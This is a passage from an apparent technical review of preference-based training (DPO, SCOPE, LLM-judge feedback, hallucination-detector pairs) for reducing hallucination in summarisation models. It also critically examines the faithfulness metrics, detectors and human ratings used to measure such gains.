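In *SCOPE* (2025), Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues used DPO specifically against unfaithful text. Their method needs no human labels, and none of the tools for recognising names or translating text that CLIFF relies on:

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on half of the training data by maximum likelihood.
2. For each document in the other half, generate an unfaithful summary one token at a time. With probability α, the next token comes from the original pretrained model, which sees the summary so far but not the document. Otherwise it comes from the fine-tuned model, which sees both.
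3. Train the fine-tuned model with DPO, using the reference as the preferred summary and the generated one as the rejected summary.

The model that is not given the document continues the sentence with whatever usually comes next in text. After "a furniture warehouse in", for example, it could supply almost any city. The resulting errors should resemble those a summariser makes when it relies on general patterns instead of its source. Fine-tuning on only half of the data lowered AlignScore on XSum's validation articles slightly, from 56.4 to 56.2.

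The table shows results for Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. PubMed here is a set of medical articles whose conclusions the model has to summarise. Context-aware decoding leaves the trained model unchanged. As the model generates a summary, the method lowers the probability of words that the model would also predict without the document.

| | AlignScore, XSum | ROUGE-L, XSum | AlignScore, SAMSum | ROUGE-L, SAMSum | AlignScore, PubMed | ROUGE-L, PubMed |
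|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 56.3 | 34.9 | 80.7 | 45.2 | 46.9 | 24.6 |
| CLIFF | 57.5 | 35.6 | 81.3 | 44.7 | 45.6 | 24.0 |
| Context-aware decoding | 57.6 | 33.7 | 81.7 | 45.0 | 52.7 | 22.5 |
| SCOPE | 65.1 | 27.6 | 83.7 | 42.2 | 58.2 | 24.0 |

SCOPE had the highest AlignScore on all three datasets, with gains over maximum likelihood of 8.8 points on XSum, 3.0 on SAMSum and 11.3 on PubMed. The researchers had used AlignScore to choose the settings for every method, so other measures are a useful check, and SCOPE also improved on these. On XSum, FactCC rose from 74.6 to 89.1 and QuestEval from 32.0 to 38.8.

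CLIFF barely helped Llama-2-7B, and on PubMed it slightly lowered AlignScore. Duong and colleagues suspect that methods designed for smaller encoder-decoder models do not transfer well to current decoder-only language models. The comparison may be a little unfair to CLIFF, because they used its mask-and-fill negative examples rather than the low-confidence ones that had worked best on XSum. The comparison also cannot show whether SCOPE's advantage comes from DPO's loss or from better negative examples, since the two methods differ in both.

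### What SCOPE's gains cost

On XSum, training with SCOPE gave a ROUGE-L score 7.3 points lower than maximum-likelihood training did. Dropping invented details explains some of this gap, but results from other models suggest that it doesn't explain all of it. With Llama-2-13B, AlignScore rose by 9.5 points and ROUGE-L fell by 4.6, whereas with Mistral-7B, AlignScore rose by only 5.0 and ROUGE-L fell by 11.6. If ROUGE-L fell mainly because invented details were dropped, it should have fallen least with Mistral-7B.

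Copying is another likely cause of the gain in AlignScore. Duong and colleagues note that SCOPE's XSum summaries contain fewer hallucinations but tend to quote the article directly. They do not report how much copying increased, so its contribution is unknown.

A higher β, which penalises the model more for drifting from its starting point, reduces the loss in ROUGE-L. In a test of different values of β on XSum, AlignScore was 65.4 and ROUGE-L 30.7 with β at 0.1. With β at 1, AlignScore was 59.3 and ROUGE-L 33.8, about the same ROUGE-L as before DPO. The model could therefore gain about three points of AlignScore with almost no loss in ROUGE-L, but the larger gain required moving further from the reference summaries.

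The researchers also had GPT-4 compare each method's output with that of the likelihood-trained Llama-2-7B and choose the more faithful summary. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged each method's summary better or worse; the rest were ties.

| | XSum, better / worse | SAMSum, better / worse | PubMed, better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIFF | 50.6% / 37.4% | 25.9% / 28.5% | 41.7% / 40.8% |
| SCOPE | 61.0% / 36.3% | 58.1% / 33.5% | 74.5% / 22.8% |

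GPT-4 preferred SCOPE's summaries to the likelihood-trained model's on every dataset, but on XSum it judged them less faithful in more than a third of cases, a more modest result than the automatic scores suggest. The paper lists SCOPE's losses on PubMed as 2.75% and its ties as 22.75%, but its significance test is consistent only with the two figures swapped.

People evaluated SCOPE only on a related task, describing Wikipedia tables in one sentence, where it also raised the automatic scores. Across 125 examples, five annotators found SCOPE's description more faithful in 40.0% of cases and less faithful in 15.2%. GPT-4's figures for this task were similar, at 35.0% and 17.7%, which is some evidence that its judgements are reliable. However, checking a sentence against a few table cells is much easier than checking a summary against an article.

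### How much noise the rejected summaries need

The value of α determines how unfaithful the rejected text is. One table lists Daniel Henry Chamberlain as the 76th governor of South Carolina, taking office in December 1874. With α at 0.1, the generated description is mostly right but adds that he was the first governor elected by popular vote. With α at 0.5, the description calls him the 7th governor, gives the year as 1974 and adds a political party. With α at 0.8, the description is about a Japanese astronomer.

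Duong and colleagues trained models with different amounts of noise and tracked the probabilities of the preferred and rejected texts. They found three kinds of outcome:

- With little noise, the two texts were so similar that training lowered the probability of both. The model began to repeat itself, and its scores fell sharply.
- With α between 0.4 and 0.6, the preferred text kept its probability while the rejected text lost probability steadily. Faithfulness improved most in this range.
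- With more noise, the model could tell the texts apart so easily that it learned almost nothing, and its results were close to those of ordinary fine-tuning.

The first outcome is a harmful case of likelihood displacement. The researchers attribute it to similarity, but Ye and colleagues' results with similar pairs suggest that wrong labels may also contribute. With α at 0, the rejected summary is the fine-tuned model's own output. On XSum, that output is faithful about as often as the reference, so training the model to prefer the reference does not reliably teach it to be faithful.

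Noise may also explain how SCOPE can improve faithfulness on XSum even though most of the preferred summaries contain unsupported details. About half of the tokens in a rejected summary come from a model that cannot see the article, so the summary usually contains far more unsupported detail than even a poor reference. The preferred summary is then the more faithful of the two, even if it is not entirely faithful.

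DPO's exact loss seems to matter less than the preference pairs used for training. Duong and colleagues got nearly the same faithfulness scores on table descriptions when they replaced DPO's loss with ORPO, a related loss that does not need a starting model.

### Preferences from search methods and language models

SCOPE's rejected summaries come from an artificial procedure. Other researchers pair summaries that models generate in the ordinary way, so they need some way to decide which is better. Choi and colleagues preferred summaries produced by beam search to random samples. Training GPT-J on these pairs raised its AlignScore on Reddit posts from 89.2 to 91.6, while training it on human comparisons lowered the score to 88.1. Maximum-likelihood training on the beam search summaries alone gave 89.9.

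With other models, the benefit was less consistent. When Choi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on Reddit posts, AlignScore rose only from 84.9 to 85.3, while extra maximum-likelihood training on more reference summaries raised it to 87.9. For BART on XSum, a search method designed to favour faithful summaries scored 67.8 without new training, compared with 66.4 for DPO.

They also repeated the training, each time using the latest model to write the preferred summaries. Faithfulness kept improving, but copying also increased, and by the third round a sample summary was almost identical to the title of the post. Beam search tends to copy a little, and each round of training strengthens that tendency.

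People compared summaries from Choi and colleagues' model with those from DPO on human preferences in 100 cases. The researchers had picked 50 cases in which AlignScore rated their model's summary much higher and 50 in which it rated the other higher. People chose Choi and colleagues' model 51% of the time, but because the cases were selected this way, that figure does not show that the two were equally good overall. People's choices matched AlignScore's ratings in 69 cases.

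A stronger language model can instead judge each summary. In *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) used 13 models to summarise 14,000 documents from seven datasets, including news, medical papers, government reports and conversations. They scored the summaries with Llama 3 models and formed about 92,000 pairs in which one summary scored clearly higher than the other. They then used DPO to train the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on these pairs.

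They tried four kinds of scoring. The weakest used a single overall score from the eight-billion-parameter model itself. The most detailed used the 70-billion-parameter model to check every sentence for faithfulness and every key fact for coverage. Human annotators then checked summaries of 70 documents, ten from each dataset:

| | Faithful sentences | Key facts covered | Sentences that contain a key fact |
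|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 90.2% | 63.6% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3 70B, prompted | 95.3% | 65.9% | 79.2% |
| 8B with DPO, one score from the 8B model | 86.8% | 66.9% | 82.6% |
| 8B with DPO, one score from the 70B model | 94.7% | 67.5% | 84.0% |
| 8B with DPO, three overall scores from the 70B model | 92.5% | 66.4% | 86.9% |
| 8B with DPO, detailed checks by the 70B model | 98.0% | 69.7% | 95.9% |

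Training on the detailed checks cut the share of unfaithful sentences from 9.8% to 2.0%, and the summaries covered more key facts. The trained model also did better than the model that had judged its training data, a prompted model almost nine times its size. Training on the weak judge's scores made the summaries less faithful.

The detailed checks probably helped because they produced harder comparisons. When the larger judge gave overall scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, 81% of the rejected summaries came from three older models, including BART, compared with only 31% when it used the detailed checks. If most rejected summaries come from older models, a model can learn to avoid their style without learning to check facts.

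Song and colleagues also compared DPO with several kinds of maximum-likelihood training, this time using Llama 3 70B to grade the summaries. The last column shows how original the wording is, and higher scores mean less copying.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Faithful sentences | Key facts covered | Original wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompted) | 86.4% | 58.3% | 0.696 |
| Maximum likelihood on the datasets' reference summaries | 77.4% | 49.6% | 0.516 |
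| Maximum likelihood on the best of the 13 summaries | 89.4% | 55.1% | 0.588 |
| DPO with detailed checks | 93.1% | 61.4% | 0.691 |

These results are strong evidence that comparing summaries helps large language models beyond giving them better examples to imitate. Models trained to imitate the best summaries became more faithful, but they covered fewer key facts and copied more from the source. DPO avoided both problems. The judge that graded these summaries had also supplied the preferences for training. However, the researchers saw the same trends when GPT-4o was the grader, and the human results agree.

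Preference pairs need to cover more than one quality. When pairs differed only in completeness, faithfulness fell by 1.8 percentage points, and when they differed only in conciseness, the share of key facts covered fell by 9.0 points. Pairs chosen for faithfulness alone raised faithfulness to 94.2% with almost no loss of coverage, so the improvement from DPO on these datasets did not come from leaving out key facts.

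Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model used the same scores but lowered the share of faithful sentences to 84.2%. Song and colleagues suggest that a reward model based on Llama 3 8B could not assess the summaries accurately.

### Preferences from hallucination detectors

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (May 2026) trained a model to prefer revisions guided by a hallucination detector to its own first drafts, and compared this training with other methods. The model wrote discharge instructions for hospital patients and revised each draft until the detector found no more hallucinations or the cycle reached a limit.

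Two clinicians counted the hallucinations in each summary without knowing which model had written it, and then settled their disagreements. They also rated the summaries from 1 to 5. The first five rows of the table are for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model.

| | Hallucinations | Consistency with the notes | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 29 | 4.08 | 3.23 | 4.05 |
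| Fine-tuned by maximum likelihood | 57 | 3.03 | 3.03 | 4.53 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 | 3.85 | 4.20 | 4.58 |
| Revision with the better detector | 22 | 4.13 | 3.95 | 4.53 |
| DPO on drafts and revisions | 15 | 4.40 | 3.90 | 4.05 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 36 | 3.55 | 4.08 | 4.73 |

Asking the model to revise its own work did not reduce hallucinations unless a detector marked the errors. DPO worked better than revision, even though its training pairs came from the other detector, whose guided revisions still contained 25 hallucinations. A model that learned only to imitate those revisions would probably make about as many errors as they contain. DPO also trains the model on the difference between draft and revision, so the model can learn to make fewer errors than the revisions do.

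The DPO-trained model scored well above the prompted model on relevance, so it does not seem to have avoided errors by leaving out important information. Maximum-likelihood training on clinicians' summaries produced more fluent text than DPO but almost four times as many hallucinations.

The size of the benefit depended on the model. Hallucinations fell from 26 to 13 for a three-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 15 to 13 for a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. One clinician made these counts, so they are less reliable, and a change of two could easily be chance.

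Lakara and colleagues studied the effect of model size more systematically in *TrueBrief*, from January 2026. They damaged reference summaries by having a language model replace names and other details with false ones, then rewrite some sentences and add unsupported material. They then used DPO to train Qwen2.5 models of four sizes to prefer the undamaged summaries. The table gives the share of statements that GPT-4o judged faithful to the source.

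| Parameters | Prompted | Maximum likelihood | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

DPO's advantage over maximum likelihood shrank as models grew and disappeared at three billion parameters. Larger models already make fewer errors, so they have less to gain. The artificial errors may also have been too easy for them to recognise. Song and colleagues instead used summaries written by models, and DPO still helped Llama 3 70B, raising its share of faithful sentences from 93.1% to 95.0% by the automatic measure. Larger models may therefore benefit from preference training only if the rejected summaries contain errors the models might make themselves.

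The type of damage mattered even for the smallest model. Replacing names and other details without adding unsupported material gave a faithfulness score of 0.71, slightly lower than with maximum-likelihood training.

### Training compared with prompting a stronger model

Most methods in this field aim to repair a model that has learned from flawed reference summaries, but a general-purpose language model can write summaries on request without training on such references. Duong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers, and then had it summarise XSum articles. The model's AlignScore was 84.7, compared with 56.3 for the model fine-tuned on XSum and 65.1 for SCOPE.

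Its ROUGE-L score was only 19.5, because its summaries did not resemble the BBC's introductions. They may also have copied more from the articles, so the difference in AlignScore probably overstates the difference in faithfulness. Still, the difference suggests that much of the hallucination on XSum comes from training a model to imitate XSum's summaries. Someone who wants a faithful summary of a news article has little reason to train a model this way. SCOPE also improved the general model, but only from 84.7 to 86.6.

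Model size can also matter more than training. In *TrueBrief*, the prompted three-billion-parameter model scored 0.91 for faithfulness, against 0.77 for the half-billion-parameter model after DPO. Similarly, in the clinical study, the prompted Gemma model made 15 hallucinations, the same number as the much larger Llama model after DPO.

However, a stronger general model is not always more faithful. GPT-5 made 36 hallucinations in the clinical study, more than the prompted Llama model and over twice as many as the trained one. It also had the highest fluency score and a higher relevance score than the trained model. The hallucination counts are totals, so GPT-5 may have made more errors partly because it wrote more. But clinicians also scored it lower for consistency with the notes, 3.55 against 4.40. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

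Error rates for prompted models vary widely with the test. The clinical paper cites rates of roughly 40% to 50% for recent language models on FaithBench. That benchmark consists of difficult cases on which automatic detectors disagree, so these rates are a poor guide to how often models err on ordinary documents. In the human evaluation by Song and colleagues, 4.7% of the sentences from the prompted Llama 3 70B were unfaithful. The FaithBench rates also count summaries rather than sentences, and a summary counts as hallucinated if any of its sentences is wrong. If errors occurred independently in 4.7% of sentences, about 21% of five-sentence summaries would contain at least one.

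Training a small model still makes sense where an organisation cannot send its documents to an outside company. Lakara and colleagues, who work at the bank JPMorgan Chase, give regulation, security and lower cost as reasons for using small models. The best of the trained models in these studies can match or beat much larger prompted models on the task they were trained for. For a single task with many documents, training may soon cost less than running the larger model.

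Another option is to use more computation for each summary. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) has an unmodified model write several summaries, which are then split into sentences. A program scores each sentence for relevance and for support in the source, then picks a limited number that do not repeat each other. It arranges them in the order their content appears in the source.

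On Multi-News, where each summary covers several articles, this raised the AlignScore of the prompted Llama 3 8B from 59.0 to 72.6. ROUGE fell, as it usually does in such experiments. Human judges rated the selected summaries as more consistent with the source and more relevant, but slightly less coherent, since the sentences come from different drafts. Unlike DPO, the method must generate and score several drafts for every new document, but it needs no preference pairs and works with any model that can write a summary.

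## Whether the measured gains are gains in faithfulness

Most of the evidence that sequence-level training reduces hallucination consists of automatic scores. A higher score is weak evidence of this unless the metric correlates with the errors that people find when they check summaries by hand. Even then, the score may have risen because the model copies more of the article or writes shorter summaries.

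### How well the scores follow marked errors

Cao and Wang compared several measures with the errors their annotators marked in summaries by BART and PEGASUS. A good measure should have a correlation close to -1, because its score should fall as errors increase. A correlation of 0 means that the score does not tend to rise or fall with errors.

| | QuestEval | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
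| Share of wrong tokens, XSum | -0.43 | -0.02 | -0.13 |
| Number of errors, XSum | -0.25 | -0.15 | -0.03 |
| Share of wrong tokens, CNN/DailyMail | -0.33 | -0.13 | -0.06 |
| Number of errors, CNN/DailyMail | -0.29 | -0.12 | -0.08 |

QuestEval's scores had the strongest correlation with the share of wrong tokens, but at -0.43 that share accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the scores. FactCC's correlation on XSum was almost zero, worse than that of ROUGE-L, which does not use the article at all. One likely reason is that FactCC was trained on swapped names and numbers, whereas most errors on XSum are additions. The annotators also agreed only moderately on which words were wrong, which weakens every correlation.

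A measure that is unreliable for single summaries can still be useful for comparing averages over thousands of them, because random errors largely cancel out. Systematic errors remain, though, and training on a measure can lead a model to write the summaries that the measure overrates. Choosing summaries by their score carries the same risk. When Cao and Wang used FactCC to choose among PEGASUS's candidate summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, the FactCC score rose from 44.44 to 61.04, while the QuestEval score fell slightly from 50.21 to 50.15.

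For EFactSum, which ranks its training candidates partly by FactCC, the results on DAE are therefore better evidence than the FactCC scores.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) object more generally to measures that need no reference summary in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*. They argue that such a measure amounts to using one text-generating model to evaluate another. A developer can then search for whatever output scores highest, and the measure gives higher scores to models similar to the one it is built on. They recommend these measures for diagnosing a model's behaviour, but not for tracking progress. Their objection applies to DPO experiments in which the same language model supplies the preferences and scores the results, unless people also check the summaries.

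### A shared bias towards copied text

A second measure is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first, but FactCC and DAE both tend to give copied text high scores. Researchers measure copying by coverage, the share of a summary's words that occur in the article, and by density, the average length of the copied passages. Warehouse summaries A and B both have coverage of 89%, because Leeds and Bradford both appear in the article. The faithful summary C, "Blaze wrecks Leeds furniture warehouse", has coverage of 80%, so a measure that relied on coverage would rank it below B, which has the wrong city.

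In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) tested this with human ratings of CNN/DailyMail summaries from 16 systems. FactCC's correlation was 0.36 with the human ratings but 0.59 with density; DAE's were 0.38 and 0.76. Density alone predicted the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and significantly better than FactCC.

Density predicts faithfulness on this collection because systems that copy more also tend to be more faithful. Durmus and colleagues tested how often each measure identified which of two systems people had rated more faithful. Guessing would be right half the time. To see how the measures perform without this correlation, they repeated the test using only systems that were already fairly faithful and copied little.

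| | All pairs | Faithful systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| New measure trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

FactCC and DAE did worse than guessing on the systems that matter most for abstractive summarisation. The exact percentages are uncertain because the second column covers only some of the 16 systems. The new measure is a classifier trained on FactCC's data. A second network, trained alongside it, learns to predict density from the classifier's internal representation. Training adjusts that representation to make the prediction harder, so the classifier has to rely on something other than copying.

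Both measures may therefore have exaggerated BRIO's loss of faithfulness, since its summaries copy less, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Comparing models that copy equally

Copying is a problem for human ratings too, because summaries that copy more from the source are usually more faithful. A method can therefore earn better ratings by making the model copy more, without making it better at writing its own sentences. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, proposed comparing each method with a likelihood-trained model that copies just as much.

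They sorted the training examples by the coverage of their reference summaries, divided them into quarters, and fine-tuned a separate BART model on each quarter by maximum likelihood. Three crowd workers then judged whether each model's summaries of 200 articles were faithful. Plotting faithfulness against coverage for the four models gives a curve that estimates how faithful a model should be at any level of copying. A method above the curve has improved faithfulness by more than copying would explain.

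They used Gigaword and WikiHow for these tests because CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries copy too much from the source articles and too many of XSum's are unfaithful. The table shows the results on Gigaword. The last column gives the curve's value at each model's coverage, interpolated linearly between the four points.

| Model | Coverage | Faithful | Curve at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
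| Quarter that copies least | 50.3% | 71.8% | |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | |
| Quarter that copies most | 86.9% | 89.2% | |
| Maximum likelihood on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Training only on words that DAE accepts | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss truncation fell below the curve on both datasets. Training only on the words that DAE accepts was above the curve on WikiHow but not on Gigaword. Ladhak and colleagues' own selector was above it on both. The selector takes one summary from each of the four models, keeps those that a retrained version of FactCC classifies as faithful, and picks the one that copies least.

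Ladhak and colleagues conclude that the earlier methods gained mostly by copying more. Their Gigaword figures also allow a more favourable reading, in which copying explains little of the gain from loss truncation. Loss truncation raised faithfulness by 3.8 percentage points over ordinary training on all the data, whereas the curve rises by only 0.6 points between the two models' levels of coverage. The model trained on all the data was well below the curve, perhaps because it learned from references that vary widely in how freely they paraphrase. With 200 summaries per model, differences of one or two points could also be due to chance.

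Faithfulness does not require heavy copying. When Ladhak and colleagues used the human judgements to pick the best of the four summaries for each Gigaword article, 98.0% of the ratings were "faithful" and coverage was only 63.6%.

Loss truncation and the DAE-based method both keep the maximum-likelihood loss, so these tests do not show whether contrastive or ranking losses work by increasing copying. Dixit and colleagues give some evidence on that, having measured originality of wording with a score called MINT. The adjusted FactCC in the table gives credit for such originality.

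| | MINT, BART | Adjusted FactCC, BART | MINT, PEGASUS | Adjusted FactCC, PEGASUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 57.94 | 42.14 | 25.21 | 44.12 |
| CLIFF | 52.18 | 39.77 | 25.31 | 43.36 |
| EFactSum | 60.70 | 47.47 | 31.24 | 48.61 |

EFactSum improved on maximum-likelihood training in both respects, whereas CLIFF's adjusted score fell with both models. However, the adjusted score depends on FactCC, which was also used in EFactSum's training, so it does not remove the doubt about using FactCC to evaluate EFactSum.

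Among later methods, DPO with detailed checks by Llama 3 70B provides some of the best evidence that the gains don't just come from copying the source, because the originality of the summaries' wording hardly changed.

### Detectors on summaries by language models

FactCC and DAE date from a time when most summarisers were fine-tuned models like BART. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested newer detectors on 750 summaries, produced by ten language models that each summarised the same 75 passages. They chose passages on whose summaries five popular detectors had disagreed, then had people mark the hallucinations. They scored each detector by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on hallucinated summaries and on acceptable ones, for which guessing gives 50%.

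The best detector, which used GPT-4o to check summaries claim by claim, reached only 62.3%. GPT-4o reached at most 56.2% when judging whole summaries, and the larger version of AlignScore reached 52.0%. For most detectors, more than 70% of mistakes were clear hallucinations that the detector missed, so these detectors would greatly underestimate hallucination rates on such cases.

AlignScore's result matters because several DPO studies, including *SCOPE*, rely on this metric. But FaithBench is difficult by design. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) also tested the same kinds of detector on three other datasets. The AggreFact summaries in their test come from fine-tuned T5, BART and PEGASUS models, and the summaries in the other datasets come from language models.

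| Balanced accuracy | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, whole summary | 72.7% | 52.8% | 57.4% | 50.3% |
| AlignScore, claim by claim | 73.9% | 67.9% | 56.1% | 62.8% |
| GPT-4o, whole summary | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% |

AlignScore was moderately accurate on the older kind of summary but often little better than guessing on summaries by language models. It may rank summaries better than its balanced accuracy suggests, since balanced accuracy also depends on the cut-off between faithful and unfaithful. Even so, a rise of a few points in AlignScore is weak evidence that a training method has made a language model's summaries more faithful.

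Tamber and colleagues got much better results by showing the judge human annotations of other summaries of the same article. With these annotations, the language model o3-mini reached 84.0% on FaithBench, compared with 68.8% at best without them. The approach works only for articles that people have already annotated, but this is a minor limitation when researchers compare training methods on a fixed test set.

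More recent work shows that detection is still difficult. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, tested how well detectors could mark the exact words that a source does not support. On summaries, a prompted GPT-5-mini scored an F1 of 0.495, where 1 would mean that it marked all the unsupported words and no others. A detector trained on RAGTruth scored 0.835 on summaries from that dataset but 0.469 on summaries from all the datasets together. A detector that works well on one kind of document may therefore be a poor source of rewards or preferences for another. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) similarly reports that, on short descriptions of hotels, simple word overlap beat most trained detectors, and that some language models marked too many errors and others too few.

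Judges do better on older news summaries. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* that GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human labels on 86% to 89% of summaries in two collections. But people had labelled only 18.4% of the summaries in the larger collection as hallucinated, so a judge that accepted every summary would have agreed with the labels about 82% of the time. Both judges are small models from 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 may be more accurate.

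Liu, Brahma and Henao (2026) try to correct the scores themselves in *Calibrating Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Summarization*. They train a model to predict the scores of an evaluator that takes more compute to run. They then group similar pairs of documents and summaries and adjust the predictions within each group so that, for example, summaries with a predicted score of 0.85 also average 0.85 from the evaluator. Because the predictions are adjusted to match another model's scores rather than human judgements, they can repeat that model's mistakes.

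Using several measures does not solve the problem if scores on some of them are already at the maximum. Wang and colleagues, who build summaries by choosing sentences from several drafts, report five faithfulness measures. On TofuEval, their method scored a perfect 100 on one of these with both BART and Llama 3, so that measure could not have detected any further improvement.

### What human ratings can settle

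Human ratings avoid many of these problems, but most studies collect few ratings. If 40% of one model's summaries and 45% of another's are faithful, a study would need about 1,500 summaries from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. With 100 from each, the difference would have to be about 14 points to be significant. Using the same articles for both models lowers these numbers somewhat. The 29-point gain in human ratings for reinforcement learning with entailment feedback is large enough to be convincing, but the gap between CLIFF and a small BART model in the ratings for *FactPEGASUS*, less than five points, is too small.

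Agreement between raters also depends on what they are rating. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Three judges compared CLIFF's summaries with those from maximum-likelihood training. Their alpha for factual consistency was 0.62 on XSum and 0.89 on CNN/DailyMail, but for informativeness it was only 0.33 and 0.34. CLIFF's gain in faithfulness is therefore much more certain than its small loss of informativeness on XSum. The agreement on faithfulness may be slightly inflated, because highlighted errors in the likelihood-trained model's summaries drew all the judges' attention to the same mistakes.

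Even experts miss hallucinations. Most of the annotators for FaithBench specialised in detecting them, yet Bao and colleagues report that agreement (alpha) between annotators working alone was sometimes as low as 0. After the annotators discussed their disagreements, alpha was 0.749 for separating clear hallucinations from faithful summaries.

Published human labels also contain errors. When both of the language models that Atasoy and colleagues tested disagreed with a label, two of the paper's authors reviewed the case. They agreed with the models 71% of the time in one collection and 87% in the other, SummEval, but they could see the models' reasons, which may have swayed them. Durmus and colleagues used ratings from SummEval, so label errors probably lowered the correlations they found too.

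Raters also need a rule for statements that are true but unsupported. Cao and Wang excused them if Wikipedia confirmed them, whereas Bao and colleagues label them "benign" and have a separate label for questionable cases. The choice can change how models rank. On FaithBench's difficult passages, 48.0% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contained a clear, unwelcome hallucination, tying it for third among ten models. Also counting benign and questionable cases raised its rate to 82.7% and dropped it to seventh.

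The choice of rule also affects how much training appears to help. If a model learns to leave out a correct first name that the article lacks, its hallucination rate drops under the strict rule but not under the lenient one. Cao and Wang noticed slightly less of this background knowledge in CLIFF's summaries, so a stricter rule might have made CLIFF look better.

An automatic judge's verdicts also depend on the rule it is given. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had language models judge 900 answers that people had labelled for factual correctness. Most judges agreed better with the human labels when asked whether an answer was correct than when asked whether the reference answer supported it. In summarisation, support from the source is usually the right test, but a paper should print the judge's instructions so that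 readers can tell which rule the judge followed.

### What a fair comparison requires

A fair comparison with maximum likelihood changes only the training objective. Both models should start from the same pretrained model, learn from the same data and generate summaries in the same way. The last condition is easy to overlook, but when Song, Park and colleagues retested CLIFF, changing only how PEGASUS searched for a summary raised the QuestEval score on XSum by 1.17 points, over three times the gain from CLIFF.

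Researchers should also make any summaries they generate for the new method available to the likelihood-trained baseline. If they train DPO on pairs of summaries, they should train one likelihood model on the preferred summary from each pair. Otherwise, the new method may score higher because it had better examples, not because it compared good summaries with bad ones.

At least one evaluation measure should not have been used to train the model, choose its settings or decide when to stop training. It should also work differently from the training measure. For a model trained on FactCC, a question-answering measure or a claim-by-claim check would be a better test than DAE, which shares FactCC's bias towards copying.

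People should then rate enough summaries to detect a difference of the size claimed. They should not know which model wrote each summary or see errors highlighted in only one model's summaries, and ideally they should not be the researchers who developed the method.

A study should report how long each model's summaries are and how much they copy from the source. Lakara and colleagues found that shorter responses tended to get higher faithfulness scores, so they chose their best model by the average of faithfulness and completeness. Counting errors per claim as well as per summary helps show whether a model has become more accurate or just produces fewer claims.

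Few studies meet all these conditions. Liu, Ni and colleagues' work on hospital records comes close, but the two researchers who judged the summaries compared the trained model only with the original Llama. The evidence for its advantage over maximum-likelihood training therefore still comes only from the automatic judge.
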